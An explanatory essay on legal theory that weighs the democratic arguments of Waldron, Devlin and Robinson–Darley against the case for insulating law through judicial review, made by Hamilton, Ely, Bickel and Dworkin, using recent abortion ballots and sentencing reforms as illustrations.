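# Does law add up a society's values, and should lawyers and judges shield it from public moral opinion?

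## What it means for law to add up a society's values

Lawmaking aggregates values, meaning that it turns many people's differing values into one result that binds everyone, such as a statute or a constitutional amendment. Legal and political theorists disagree about how faithfully the result sums up what people value, and about how much power the public's moral views should have over it. Electoral moral opinion is the public's moral views as they act on law through elections, referendums and officials' fear of losing office. One position is that law should express the values of the people who live under it, and that electoral moral opinion is the proper means of changing it. The opposing position is that legal professionals (judges, prosecutors, practising lawyers, and members of commissions that draft laws or sentencing guidelines) should shield law from electoral moral opinion.

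### Three questions that people run together

- Does the law of a society match what its people value? This is a matter of fact, and surveys and votes bear on it.
- Should the law match what they value? No survey can settle that.
- Could an outsider work out what people value by reading their law? The outsider would be using law as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know.

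Suppose an island's law bars members of a small sect from teaching in schools, and eight in ten islanders approve. The law matches what most islanders value. Whether it should is a separate question, since an islander could accept the figure and still want the ban repealed. A visitor who knows the island only from its legal code would read the ban and correctly conclude that the islanders distrust the sect. But the code also bans card games, with the same wording and the same fine. The islanders' great-grandparents copied that ban with the rest of a mainland code, nobody enforces it, and most islanders play cards every week. The visitor would wrongly conclude that the islanders disapprove of card games, because the text doesn't show which bans reflect their values.

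Something close to this happened on Yap, in Micronesia, where the American legal theorist Brian Tamanaha worked early in his career as assistant attorney general. *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law* (Twining, 2003) reproduces his account. Micronesia had copied its law wholesale from the United States, so the statutes did not reflect how the Yapese lived. The law prohibited discrimination, but Yap had a thriving caste system. Trials were adversarial, though the culture worked by consensus. Yapese custom required the community itself to respond to a crime, which the official law treated as vigilantism. Elections were democratic on paper, but most candidates stood unopposed because nobody could win without the traditional leaders' approval.

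Tamanaha went on to attack what he calls mirror theories, which hold that law reflects the customs or morals of its society. Twining at first doubted that any serious jurist had held a strong form of this view, but came to agree that the metaphor is everywhere. Lawrence Friedman, for example, wrote that in the long run legal systems take the shape of their societies, as a glove takes the shape of a hand. Watson (1974) had argued nearly the reverse in *Legal Transplants*, claiming that societies mostly borrow their law or have it imposed on them. Twining thinks moderate versions of the two views are easy to reconcile. Law and society are connected, but how closely is an open question in each case. Law can also influence society. Turkey imported a new family law in the 1920s, and more than 70 years later rural people had only partly adjusted to its rules on marriage.

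Long before this debate, legal thinkers slid from claiming that law does reflect a society's values to claiming that it should. Friedrich Karl von Savigny, the German jurist who opposed putting German law into a single code, taught that law grows out of the "spirit" of a people. Bix points out in *A New Historical Jurisprudence?* that Savigny offered this as both description and advice, and that the two conflict. If a country's law always reflects the spirit of its people, then so does a foreign code that its officials adopt, and there is no reason to warn anyone against the code. The advice makes sense only if law can fail to reflect that spirit. Bix thinks it often has, since rulers and conquerors have imposed law from above at least as often as law has grown out of custom.

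### Who makes law, and how far voters can reach them

"The law" of a country comes from several kinds of lawmaker, and voters stand much closer to some of them than to others.

Constitutions set out the powers of government, usually with some rights, and rank above other law. In American states, voters often decide directly on changes to the state constitution, and in most of these states a simple majority is enough, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservatives swept the election. How did abortion measures do at the ballot?* (2024). Missouri's voters have decided on abortion this way twice, as KCUR's *Missouri's support for abortion rights only grew since last vote* (2026) reports. In 2024, 52% approved a right to "reproductive freedom" that reversed a near-total ban on abortion. State legislators, arguing that voters had not understood the question, put a repeal on the ballot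 in November 2026. On the preliminary count, 55% rejected the repeal.

Legislators make statutes, and voters can respond at the next election with a single vote that has to cover a representative's whole record. In 23 American states, voters can also challenge individual statutes through a procedure that Matsusaka (2025) describes in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*. If opponents of a new law collect enough signatures, the state holds a referendum in which voters approve or repeal it. In California, opponents have 90 days and, as of 2024, needed 546,651 signatures. Matsusaka looked at 33 laws that went through such a vote, and voters kept 55% of them.

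Regulations are detailed rules that unelected officials issue under powers a statute gives them. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court described these officials' link to voters with a phrase James Madison used in 1789, "the chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the President and the President depends on the community. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that enforces some 80 statutes and issues rules with the force of law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the President to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down that protection in June 2026, so American voters now influence the commission through the President.

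Judges also make law when they settle what an unclear statute means or build up rules from one case to the next. Many courts can also refuse to apply legislation that they find contrary to a constitution, a power called judicial review. Voters' influence over judges varies widely. American federal judges serve for life, and voters influence only their selection, through the President who nominates them and the senators who confirm them. Most states, by contrast, require sitting judges who want another term to go through some type of popular election, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Judicial Selection Significant Figures* (2015). Bolts' *Your State-by-State Guide to the 2026 Supreme Court Elections* (2026) counted 32 states with elections to their highest court that year, for more than 60 seats. One of the candidates was a Wyoming justice who had voted to strike down that state's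 abortion ban.

### What "a society's values" might refer to

Someone who claims that law matches a society's values could have at least four different things in mind.

Poll answers are the easiest to collect. But according to Participedia, an online reference on public participation, an ordinary poll gives at best a snapshot of a public with little information about the issue and little interest in it. Pollsters also tend to ask about a law in general terms, and Matsusaka warns that small changes in wording can shift the result a great deal. The result depends, too, on which answers people can choose from. In a 2024 survey of Missouri voters reported by The Christian Science Monitor, roughly half said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, nearly four in ten said it should be illegal in most cases, and about one in ten said it should be illegal in all cases. The ballot did not offer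 "illegal in most cases", so voters who held that view had to choose between a near-total ban and a right that lasts until the fetus could survive outside the womb.

People may take more care over a vote because it has real consequences and follows a campaign, and they are voting on an exact text. But that text may cover more than one issue. The repeal that Missourians rejected in 2026 combined the abortion ban and a ban on gender-related medical treatment for minors in a single question. KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026) quotes the state auditor, a Republican, who guessed that Missourians were split about 50/50 on abortion and 80/20 on the medical treatment. If the auditor was roughly right, many people who voted no agreed with one of the two bans they rejected. The result also depends on who votes. KCUR found that turnout fell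 in every county between the two votes and fell least in the Democratic strongholds, so the rise from 52% to 55% may be partly due to opponents of abortion staying home.

Considered opinion is what people think after they have had information, time and discussion. The best-known way to measure it is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. Organisers poll a representative sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them argue with one another and question experts and policy-makers, and then poll them again. Fishkin, quoted in Colorado Politics (2026), says participants come to "considered judgments" about the arguments for and against a proposal. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses deliberative polls as a standard for good persuasion, reports that average opinion often shifts substantially between the two polls. The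 second poll is an estimate of what the public *would* think under good conditions, which most people never experience, so a law could match considered opinion and still be unpopular.

Savigny cared about long-standing custom, which can be observed in what people have done for generations without asking them anything. Custom rests on more than a mood, but its age is poor evidence that everyone who lives under it approves. Yap's caste system was a custom, and its survival doesn't show how the lowest caste would have voted on it.

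### Responsiveness and congruence

Political scientists use two measures to compare law with public opinion. Responsiveness is the degree to which law moves in the same direction as public opinion. Congruence is whether the law on an issue matches what the majority wants at the time.

Matsusaka uses the minimum wage to show that law can respond to changes in public opinion without matching it. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then change their minds and want $11. A perfectly responsive government would follow the one-dollar rise and set the wage at $12, while a government that did nothing would give citizens exactly what they now want. In his second example, the wage is also $11, but citizens' preference rises from $8 to $9 and the government raises the wage to $12. That government is perfectly responsive, yet its minimum wage is three dollars higher than citizens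 want.

The same gap appears in the way researchers calculate the two measures from legislators' votes. For congruence, they score each vote 1 if it agrees with the majority in the legislator's district and 0 if it does not, and take the average. For responsiveness, they fit a line

*Y* = α + β*Y*\* + *e*

where *Y* is the legislator's vote, *Y*\* is opinion in the district, α is a constant and *e* is whatever opinion leaves unexplained. The slope β is the responsiveness. A steep slope means that legislators with more supportive districts are much likelier to vote yes, which is compatible with a good many of them voting against their own majorities. Real policies show the same pattern. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, examined 39 policies in the American states and found them highly responsive to opinion, yet congruent with the majority's wishes only half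 the time.

### Insulation and its degrees

Insulation is any arrangement or professional norm that keeps electoral moral opinion from changing law or its application. Hardly any of it is total.

Tenure is the most familiar kind of protection. Judges with seats for life have nothing to fear from voters, unlike judges who must win re-election every few years. For state supreme courts, the Brennan Center for Justice recommends a middle course in which an independent commission runs the appointments and each justice serves a single long term. Officials outside the courts can have partial protection too. On the day it exposed the trade commissioners to dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whom the President had also tried to fire. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*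 explains that this ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

Entrenchment makes a legal rule harder to change than ordinary legislation, and it can constrain either voters or legislators. Florida requires 60% of the vote for amendments that citizens propose. In 2024 an abortion rights amendment there won 57% and failed, so the state's six-week ban stayed in force despite the majority vote (WUSF, *Florida's abortion amendment falls short of the 60% threshold to pass*, 2024). In Missouri, where a simple majority is enough, entrenchment stopped legislators from restoring the old ban without going back to the voters.

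Expert commissions raise the same issue. The Sentencing Council writes the guidelines that judges in England and Wales use when they sentence offenders. According to a UK Parliament paper, its members are appointed jointly by the Lord Chancellor, who is a government minister, and the Lord Chief Justice, who is the country's most senior judge. After a quarrel over planned guidelines in 2025, the government decided that the council had too much independence. In the press release *Justice Secretary introduces democratic lock over Sentencing Council*, the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, promised to leave individual sentences to judges but said that "policy must be set by parliamentarians, who answer to the people". Under section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026*, new guidelines need the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice. Either may refuse only where that is necessary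 to maintain public confidence in criminal justice, and must give Parliament the reason. Counsel's *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales* objects that a minister's veto does not provide democratic accountability, because the guidelines still do not need Parliament's approval.

Professional norms are the softest form. Rule 2.4 of the Indiana Courts' *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* (2018) forbids judges to let "public clamor or fear of criticism" sway them, and a comment on the rule adds that they must decide cases regardless of whether the law or the litigant is popular. A rule like this doesn't change how judges are appointed or removed. Its force depends on judges taking it seriously and on colleagues thinking less of those who don't.

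Insulating judges from voters does not by itself keep the law from changing. The Supreme Court, whose judges have life tenure, created a nationwide right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973 and abolished it in 2022. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled whatever was left of a 1935 precedent. In Missouri in 2026, elected legislators pressed for change, but voters kept the law as it was.

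## The case that law should express the values of the people

There are at least three arguments for having law express the values of the people living under it. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that people who disagree about rights deserve an equal voice in settling them. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, argued that a society falls apart without a shared morality and is entitled to use law to protect it. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that people obey criminal law more readily when it blames and punishes as they would. Any of these arguments could fail without the others failing, and only Robinson and Darley's gives lawmakers much reason to track current public opinion.

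### Equal voice

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues against what he calls strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute, or change its effect, because they think it violates individual rights. His argument does not cover the weaker British kind, in which a court can declare that a statute raises a problem of rights but cannot set it aside. He also accepts that courts may hold ministers and officials to the law.

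His argument is conditional. It applies to a society that meets four assumptions:

- Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, including a legislature that all adults can vote for.
- Its courts are in reasonably good order too, and mostly unelected.
- Most of its people and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
- They still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

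"Good order" refers only to procedures. Waldron assumes that a legislature in good order will pass some unjust laws, and that people will disagree about which ones.

The assumption of disagreement matters most. Two people can both care about free speech and still disagree about whether the law may punish racist speech, without either being a bigot or a fool. Waldron rejects the suggestion that the legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, because people disagree about whether it does. They need a procedure for settling that question, and the reasons for choosing the procedure have to make sense to both sides.

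He sorts those reasons into two kinds. Outcome-related reasons favour a procedure because it is likely to reach the right answer. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to decide, whatever the right answer is. For example, a mother on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide more wisely.

Waldron finds the outcome-related reasons for preferring courts or legislatures inconclusive. Legislators may act on sectarian interests, which is a reason to prefer judges. But people unaffected by a decision may fail to appreciate the situation of those it affects, which is a reason to prefer representatives. Courts also make mistakes, both by intervening too little and by intervening too much. The U.S. Supreme Court failed to protect Americans of Japanese descent from internment during the Second World War, and between 1880 and 1935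 state and federal courts struck down about 170 labour statutes. Waldron adds that precedent and legal texts distract judges from the moral question.

He thinks nearly all the process-related reasons favour legislatures. He imagines a citizen who has lost on some question of rights and asks why these few hundred legislators should decide for millions, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't count for more. He answers that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and that majority voting among them favours neither side in advance and gives each opinion as much weight as possible while weighing all opinions equally.

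If the same citizen loses in the Supreme Court, the answers are much weaker. An elected President nominated the nine justices and elected senators confirmed them, but this is a weak link to voters compared with a legislator's regular elections. The justices also decide by majority vote, and Waldron can find no argument from fairness for this, because justices represent nobody and so can't claim the right that citizens have to count equally.

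Defenders of judicial review sometimes reply that the people bound themselves when they adopted a bill of rights, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, and that judges only enforce that commitment. Waldron answers that the people agreed on some abstract words but never on what those words require in a disputed case. The power to amend the constitution doesn't help voters who dislike a ruling much, because amendments usually need more than a majority, which puts the side that lost in court at a disadvantage. In Florida, an abortion rights amendment failed with 57% of the vote.

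*In Defense of Judicial Review* challenges the argument at its weakest point. It argues that anyone committed to individual rights has to show that the loss of democratic legitimacy under judicial review outweighs any gain in better decisions. Waldron partly agrees, saying that if either courts or legislatures were clearly better at working out what rights people have, that would count very heavily in their favour. His conclusion therefore depends on the two being about equally good at this, which he supports mostly with examples. Hutchinson (2009) takes a more strongly democratic line and doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for identifying the correct decision about a disputed right. The case for legislatures would then not depend on comparing results, but it would also be hard to say that a majority had ever got a question of rights wrong.

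### Social cohesion

The British government appointed the Wolfenden Committee to review the law on prostitution and homosexuality. In 1957 the committee recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It reasoned that some private morality is not the law's business. Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, rejected this principle but declined to give an opinion on the recommendation.

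Devlin thinks that shared ideas about how to behave, as well as about politics, hold a society together, and that a society without basic agreement about good and evil will disintegrate. Monogamy, for example, became an English institution because the English were Christian, but it now binds non-Christians as well because family life rests on it. He argues that if a society needs a common morality as much as it needs a government, it may use law to protect both. He concludes that nobody can mark out in advance a private area that the law may never enter. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but society could suffer if half the population did it.

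Devlin thought that English criminal law already expressed the people's values. Killing someone at their own request is murder, and a victim's consent is generally no defence to assault. If the law existed only to protect individuals, he argued, they could waive its protection.

Devlin says that lawmakers need more than a majority to establish what the common morality is. Under his standard of "the man in the jury box", the law should treat a practice as immoral if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree unanimously, after discussion, that it is. This is far more demanding than a poll. If 60% of a large population condemns a practice, only about one random jury in 460 would be unanimous against it before discussion. Even if 95% condemn it, just over half of juries would be unanimous.

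The test is also less demanding than one might like, because the jurors need not give reasons. Devlin thinks a society's moral judgements rest on common feeling, and that deep and genuine disgust is a good sign that a practice is close to the limit of what people will tolerate. But he adds several restraints. Society should allow as much individual freedom as its integrity permits, and should forbid a practice only after calmly judging it injurious. Lawmakers should respect privacy where they can. They should also be slow to act on new moral questions, because indignation may fade within a generation and leave a law that is hard to repeal.

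Devlin finds some support for the test in how real juries behaved. His example is the offence of having sex with a girl under sixteen. A man under twenty-four had a defence if he had reasonable grounds to think she was older. Under the law, this defence was hard to prove, but juries hardly ever convicted anyone who raised it, because they often thought the girl as much to blame as the boy. Devlin concludes that laws about morality will not work for long if jurors don't accept them.

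The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He distinguishes positive morality, which a group actually shares, from critical morality, the general principles people use to judge institutions, including positive morality itself. Whether law should enforce positive morality is a question for critical morality, so a society's approval of such enforcement cannot settle it. Devlin's claim that any society may do what it needs to preserve itself is a critical principle. Hart doubts it because, if a society were devoted mainly to cruelly persecuting a minority, its disintegration might be morally better than its survival.

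Hart also asked for evidence that societies fall apart when they stop enforcing their morality, and he didn't expect anyone to find it. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, explains that Devlin's claim can also be read as true by definition, if a society is taken to be its shared morality. Hart found this implausible, since any change in morals would then count as the end of the society. A more modest claim remains, that the majority may defend a moral environment it values against change. This claim doesn't depend on a prediction of collapse, but it lacks the urgency that made the comparison with treason persuasive.

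Hart explains Devlin's legal examples differently. He argues that the law may refuse to accept a victim's consent in order to protect people from their own weakness, as it does when it restricts narcotics. Devlin's side could also point to bigamy, which English law punishes although it leaves adultery alone. Hart argues that a public second wedding is a nuisance because it offends other people's feelings. These explanations work, but they stretch the principle Hart started from, John Stuart Mill's view that the law may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Mill was sceptical about protecting adults from themselves.

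Enforcing popular morality doesn't necessarily give power to the people. In 1961 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of a man named Shaw for publishing a directory of prostitutes. One of the charges was conspiracy to corrupt public morals, an offence that many lawyers had thought obsolete. Hart complained that almost anything people did together could now be criminal if a jury later thought it immoral. Shaw's jurors did speak for popular morality, but it was unelected judges who had decided that jurors should have that role. Parliament had recently chosen not to make prostitution itself a crime, and the judges had given prosecutors a way round that choice. One of them, Lord Simonds, suggested that even if Parliament legalised homosexual acts, the courts might still punish people for publicly encouraging them.

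Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, Devlin didn't think that moral feeling at the time was widespread or intense enough to put such acts beyond toleration. The fact that English society did not disintegrate afterwards is therefore weaker evidence against him than it looks. Ronald Dworkin, a defender of judicial review, objected instead that Devlin mistook prejudice for moral conviction. Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, describes a recent revival of the view that criminal law may enforce morality as such.

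### Compliance

Robinson and Darley's *The Utility of Desert* (1997) makes a practical case for criminal law that matches ordinary people's judgements of blame. They argue that most people avoid crime less because they fear prison than because they think it wrong and would lose the respect of family and friends. The law can add to this pressure if people trust it as a guide to what deserves condemnation. That trust matters most where people have no firm view, for instance about a new financial offence. If the law often punishes people the public thinks blameless, or lets off people the public thinks guilty, it loses its moral authority. People then stop relying on it in doubtful cases, and witnesses and jurors become less willing to help.

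Devlin had described a similar weakness in the law on abortion, which was then a crime in England. He believed that very many people saw nothing wrong with abortion, and that many of those who refrained did so because an illegal abortion was hard to get. The crime was rarely discovered unless something went badly wrong or a paid abortionist was involved, and when it was, pleas for mercy were often too strong to resist.

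This is one judge's impression, and it suggests only that a law out of step with public opinion works badly itself. Robinson and Darley's argument also requires the distrust to spread, so that people who think one law unjust become less inclined to obey or help enforce the others. Someone who despises the abortion law may still call the police about a burglary. And if trust matters most where people have no firm view of their own, losing it should do more damage in doubtful cases than in cases of robbery, which nearly everyone condemns.

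Joshua Kleinfeld's *Manifesto of Democratic Criminal Justice* (2017) extends the democratic position to punishment as a whole. Kleinfeld argues that American criminal justice has gone wrong because bureaucratic habits and incentives have cut it off from the public's sense of justice, and he would give lay people more influence over it. Plea bargaining illustrates his concern, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can settle a case without any member of the public judging what the defendant did. The opposing diagnosis blames the public's influence and would give officials and experts more control.

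Kleinfeld goes further than Waldron, who wants legislatures to have the final say over statutes but would let independent courts decide individual cases. Elections alone would not achieve what Kleinfeld proposes, because an elected chief prosecutor may still run an office that settles nearly every case in private.

### Following opinion and having the last word

Suppose that after a run of burglaries, 60% of a country's people tell pollsters that every burglar should get ten years in prison. None of the arguments implies that legislators should simply pass such a law.

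Waldron's argument sets no requirements for the content of the law. The legislators he describes sometimes put their constituents' opinions first and sometimes consider the interests of the whole society, and they debate before they vote. They could reject the ten-year sentence, and voters could replace them at the next election. His argument is an objection only to a court overruling their final decision about the burglars' rights. It therefore supports giving the people and their representatives the last word, and it is compatible with law that often doesn't match the polls.

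By Devlin's argument, legislators should wait, because sixty per cent is far short of his unanimous jury and the anger may pass. He would have them follow public opinion only when it is deep, nearly universal and likely to last. He isn't really arguing for popular control, since a judge or a king could enforce a common morality just as well.

Robinson and Darley come closest to recommending that law follow current opinion, because compliance depends on what people think now. But by opinion they mean judgements about how much blame a particular offender deserves. Someone who tells a pollster that all burglars should get ten years may think two years is plenty for a nineteen-year-old who took a bicycle from a garage. If so, a law that follows the poll could weaken the trust in the justice system that Robinson and Darley want to preserve.

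### When a majority wrongs a minority

The hardest objection to this view is that a majority can use law to mistreat people it dislikes. Waldron thinks people raise this objection too freely. The losing side in almost any dispute about rights can call the result tyranny, and both sides do so in the abortion dispute. But losing a vote is not in itself a wrong, because the losers may have been mistaken about their rights.

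Waldron distinguishes two kinds of majority and minority to explain when the charge is fair. The decisional majority and minority are the people who voted for and against a measure, while the topical majority and minority are the groups whose rights are at stake in it. He thinks the real danger arises when the two divisions coincide, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of black legislators. They don't coincide on abortion, because many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. They should rarely coincide in a society that meets his assumptions, since people there take one another's rights seriously and disagree mainly because the questions are hard.

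This is a good reply to people who call every lost vote tyranny, but it protects minorities largely by assuming that the majority respects their rights. On the island whose law bars members of a small sect from teaching, if the eight in ten islanders who approve are all outside the sect and distrust its members, the ban is what Waldron means by tyranny of the majority. He would say that the island doesn't meet his assumptions, so his core argument doesn't apply there. But somebody has to judge whether it meets them, and the islanders will probably insist that they respect everyone's rights. Waldron suggests that a society will usually qualify if it has a bill of rights that stands in some real relation to its citizens' views. The United States had a bill of rights throughout the era of racial segregation, so having one is weak evidence that a society meets his assumptions.

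In *Waldron on Democracy*, Waldron writes that a supporter of democracy should care what happens to individual rights under majority rule, since democracy and many of those rights rest on the same respect for people as moral agents. He also accepts that courts may have a special role where prejudice isolates a minority so thoroughly that it can't find allies. The Supreme Court referred to such groups in 1938 as "discrete and insular minorities".

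Even then, he says, judicial review helps only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. Its defenders assume that the elite sympathize most with a hated minority, and that judges can act on that sympathy safely because voters can't punish them. This is sometimes true. But when ordinary people are more sympathetic than the elite, they can influence the legislature through elections and have no comparable way to influence the courts. In 1842, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that protected black Americans from slave-catchers.

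The argument from equal voice also does not cover people who cannot vote. Many American states bar people in prison for serious crimes from voting, so those whom a sentencing law affects most have no say in it. Waldron could not tell them, as he tells his imaginary citizen, that they counted the same as everyone else.

The arguments from cohesion and compliance are more vulnerable, because neither requires the public to care about rights. Hart objects that Devlin would let a society enforce its conventional morality even if that morality came from ignorance or prejudice. If the islanders think that beating up a member of the sect deserves only a small fine, the argument from compliance supports a small fine. Lawmakers can reject that conclusion only by appealing to some standard other than the islanders' opinion.

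American segregation is the usual example of courts protecting a minority from a majority, and the Supreme Court did rule against segregated schools in 1954. But Waldron points out that ending segregation also took strong legislation, the Civil Rights Act. In his view, the conflict was less between courts and legislatures than between federal institutions and the states, and a national majority eventually overruled local ones.

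## The case that legal professionals should shield law from public moral opinion

People who want to insulate law from electoral moral opinion often agree on little else. Some distrust majorities, while others mainly distrust judges. They differ over what needs shielding, from whom, and who should do it:

| Argument | What it would shield | From whom | Who would shield it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Constitutional rights | Majorities and the legislators they elect | Judges with secure posts |
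| Fair process | Elections, free speech and minorities' standing in politics | Incumbents and hostile majorities | Judges |
| Filtering | Personal liberty | Popular feeling that falls short of a moral conviction | Legislators, and judges who review their reasons |
| Fixed meaning | The original meaning of the constitution | Anyone who would update it without an amendment, judges above all | Judges |
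| Moral continuity | An inherited moral order, especially in family law | Modern courts, and a public that has changed its mind | Legislators and judges |
| Predictability | Stable rules and their even application | Sudden changes, and pressure in single cases | Judges, prosecutors and practising lawyers |
| Expertise | Sentencing and other criminal policy | Angry voters and the politicians who court them | Expert commissions |

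Suppose that after a run of burglaries, 60% of a country wants a law sending every burglar to prison for ten years. A judge who guards rights might ask whether ten years is too cruel for a teenager who stole a bicycle. A judge who believes the constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted would ask whether people at that time would have called the sentence cruel. A sentencing commission would ask how many burglaries the extra years would prevent. Someone who cares only about predictability could accept the law, as long as judges didn't apply it to burglaries committed before it passed.

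### Rights and fair process

In 1788, while Americans were deciding whether to adopt the Constitution, Hamilton defended its provision for letting federal judges keep their posts for life. He thought, as he wrote in *Federalist, no. 78*, that circumstances or scheming politicians sometimes spread "ill humours" among the people. These soon give way to better information and calmer thought, but in the meantime a majority can make dangerous changes and oppress a minority. Judges need independence to resist this. In an extract in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*, he argues that nothing contributes as much to that independence as permanent tenure.

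Hamilton accepted that the people may alter or abolish their constitution. But he held that it binds them until they do so by "some solemn and authoritative act", and that until then their representatives may not ignore it, even if they know for certain what the people now want. On this view, even a lopsided poll has no legal force.

Hamilton also gave judges a task beyond enforcing the constitution, which was to soften laws that violate nobody's constitutional rights but are unjust to a particular class of citizens. Judges can narrow the reach of such laws when they apply them, and legislators who expect this will moderate their plans. Hamilton thought everyone had reason to welcome it, since people who gain from injustice now could later become its victims.

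His main argument depends on a clear difference between what the people solemnly adopted and what their legislators are now doing. That difference is clear enough if a legislature cancels an election, but much less clear in a dispute over what "equal protection of the laws" requires, because judges must supply much of the answer themselves.

Ronald Dworkin argued in "The Forum of Principle" that judicial review guarantees that a society will debate its deepest moral questions as matters of principle as well as contests of power. A prisoner or a member of a despised sect has few votes to offer a politician, but a court has to consider their claim and give reasons for its answer. Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, quotes Dworkin's further claim that judges are more likely to reach sound conclusions about rights because they escape some pressures that legislators face. Dworkin thought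 American politicians were unusually sensitive to moral principle, but that they would be less so without the legal culture that grew up around judicial review.

Earlier decisions limit which moral principles Dworkin's judge can apply. Suppose a terminally ill patient claims a constitutional right to a doctor's help in dying. As The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* explains, the judge would look at earlier decisions that protect certain private choices, such as living with one's own relatives, and ask what principle makes the best sense of them. She would have to reject a principle that fits few of those decisions, however attractive it was. If several principles fit, she has to decide which is morally best. In 1997 the Supreme Court unanimously declined to recognise a right to a doctor's help in dying, though Dworkin and five other philosophers had urged it to do so.

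John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, thought that this kind of judging let constitutional law follow whichever philosopher most justices liked. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that judges should guard only the fairness of the political process. In his view, they should stop people in power from keeping others out, for instance by restricting votes or speech, and should step in when representatives ignore a minority's interests because the majority is hostile to it. He compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored. Ely would have voted for legal abortion as a legislator, yet he attacked *Roe v. Wade* because he found no right to abortion in the constitution and no failure of the political process for the Court to correct.

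Ely's line is harder to draw than it looks. Burglars also do badly in legislatures, because most people are hostile to burglary. Ely has to explain why that hostility is fair when hostility to a religious sect is not, and explaining this requires some of the moral judgement he hoped judges could avoid.

### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel called the main objection to judicial review the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, justices whom voters did not choose overrule the representatives of people alive now. Bickel thought Hamilton's answer, that judges only enforce what the people themselves adopted, obscured the problem, because the people who adopted the Constitution are dead.

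Bickel defended judicial review all the same. He thought judges had the time, training and distance from politics to remind a society of its lasting values when legislators were busy with immediate needs. But he wanted them to use the power sparingly, and often to find a reason to delay a decision until the country was readier for it.

Ely has an easy reply to Bickel, at least on voting and speech, because a court that restores the vote to people who had lost it gives the majority more power. Dworkin's more ambitious reply, in his later work, is that democracy means government in which all citizens have equal standing. If a majority denies some people that standing, it isn't acting democratically, so a court that stops it takes nothing away from democracy. But citizens disagree about what equal standing requires, and Waldron's core case against judicial review starts from that disagreement.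 Even if Dworkin is right about what democracy means, it doesn't follow that nine judges should settle what equal standing requires.

### Whether judges reason well about morality

Dworkin could argue that judges should settle moral questions because they think about them more carefully than legislators do. Waldron suspects that lawyers and philosophers believe this because judges argue as they do, by defining terms, separating issues and replying to objections, while debate in a legislature sounds to them like a quarrel.

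However, judges also have to apply the law, and Waldron argues that they can't separate this from their moral reasoning. A precedent may cut short a promising moral argument, and a consideration may carry weight mainly because earlier judges relied on it. Philosophers also treat some of their judgements as fixed, but they can give up any of them, whereas a judge can't discard a statute because it is inconvenient. The result may be excellent legal reasoning but not good moral reasoning by philosophers' standards.

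Waldron himself develops a good reply. Officials decide on behalf of millions of people who disagree, so perhaps they shouldn't reason like a lone philosopher. A judge who works through texts and precedents stays consistent with how other officials have treated people in similar cases. Waldron discusses American judges before the Civil War who thought slavery abhorrent but enforced the laws on returning escaped slaves. Many of his students condemn these judges for not following their consciences. He suspects such critics would feel differently about a racist judge who followed his own conscience on segregation.

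But legislators also reason on behalf of a whole society. They argue directly about the merits, hundreds of them may take part, and they then vote as equals. Waldron compares how the two institutions dealt with abortion. The House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to legalise it fills about a hundred pages of the official record, and the bill had supporters and opponents in both main parties. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe* runs to about fifty pages, most of them on case law and history. Only a couple of paragraphs deal with the moral importance of reproductive choice, and a few more with the status of the fetus. For choices that every modern society faces, such as abortion or the limits of religious toleration, Waldron prefers a direct debate on the merits, even if the reasoning is worse.

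One debate and one judgment are thin evidence, especially as Waldron chose a debate he admires. He grants that real legislatures are usually more ramshackle. Even a good debate doesn't help people whose complaints legislators never discuss. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that judges deserve the last word because they reason well about morality. Waldron sees more merit in the weaker British form of judicial review, in which courts warn legislators that they may have missed something.

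### Dworkin's tests for moral convictions

Dworkin (1966), in *Wolność a moralizm* (the Polish version of his essay "Liberty and Moralism"), had earlier proposed a way to shield law from public moral opinion without depending on courts. Replying to Devlin, he accepted for the sake of argument that a society may protect its most valued institutions against conduct that the great majority morally condemns. But he thought Devlin was wrong to treat any strong and widespread feeling as moral condemnation.

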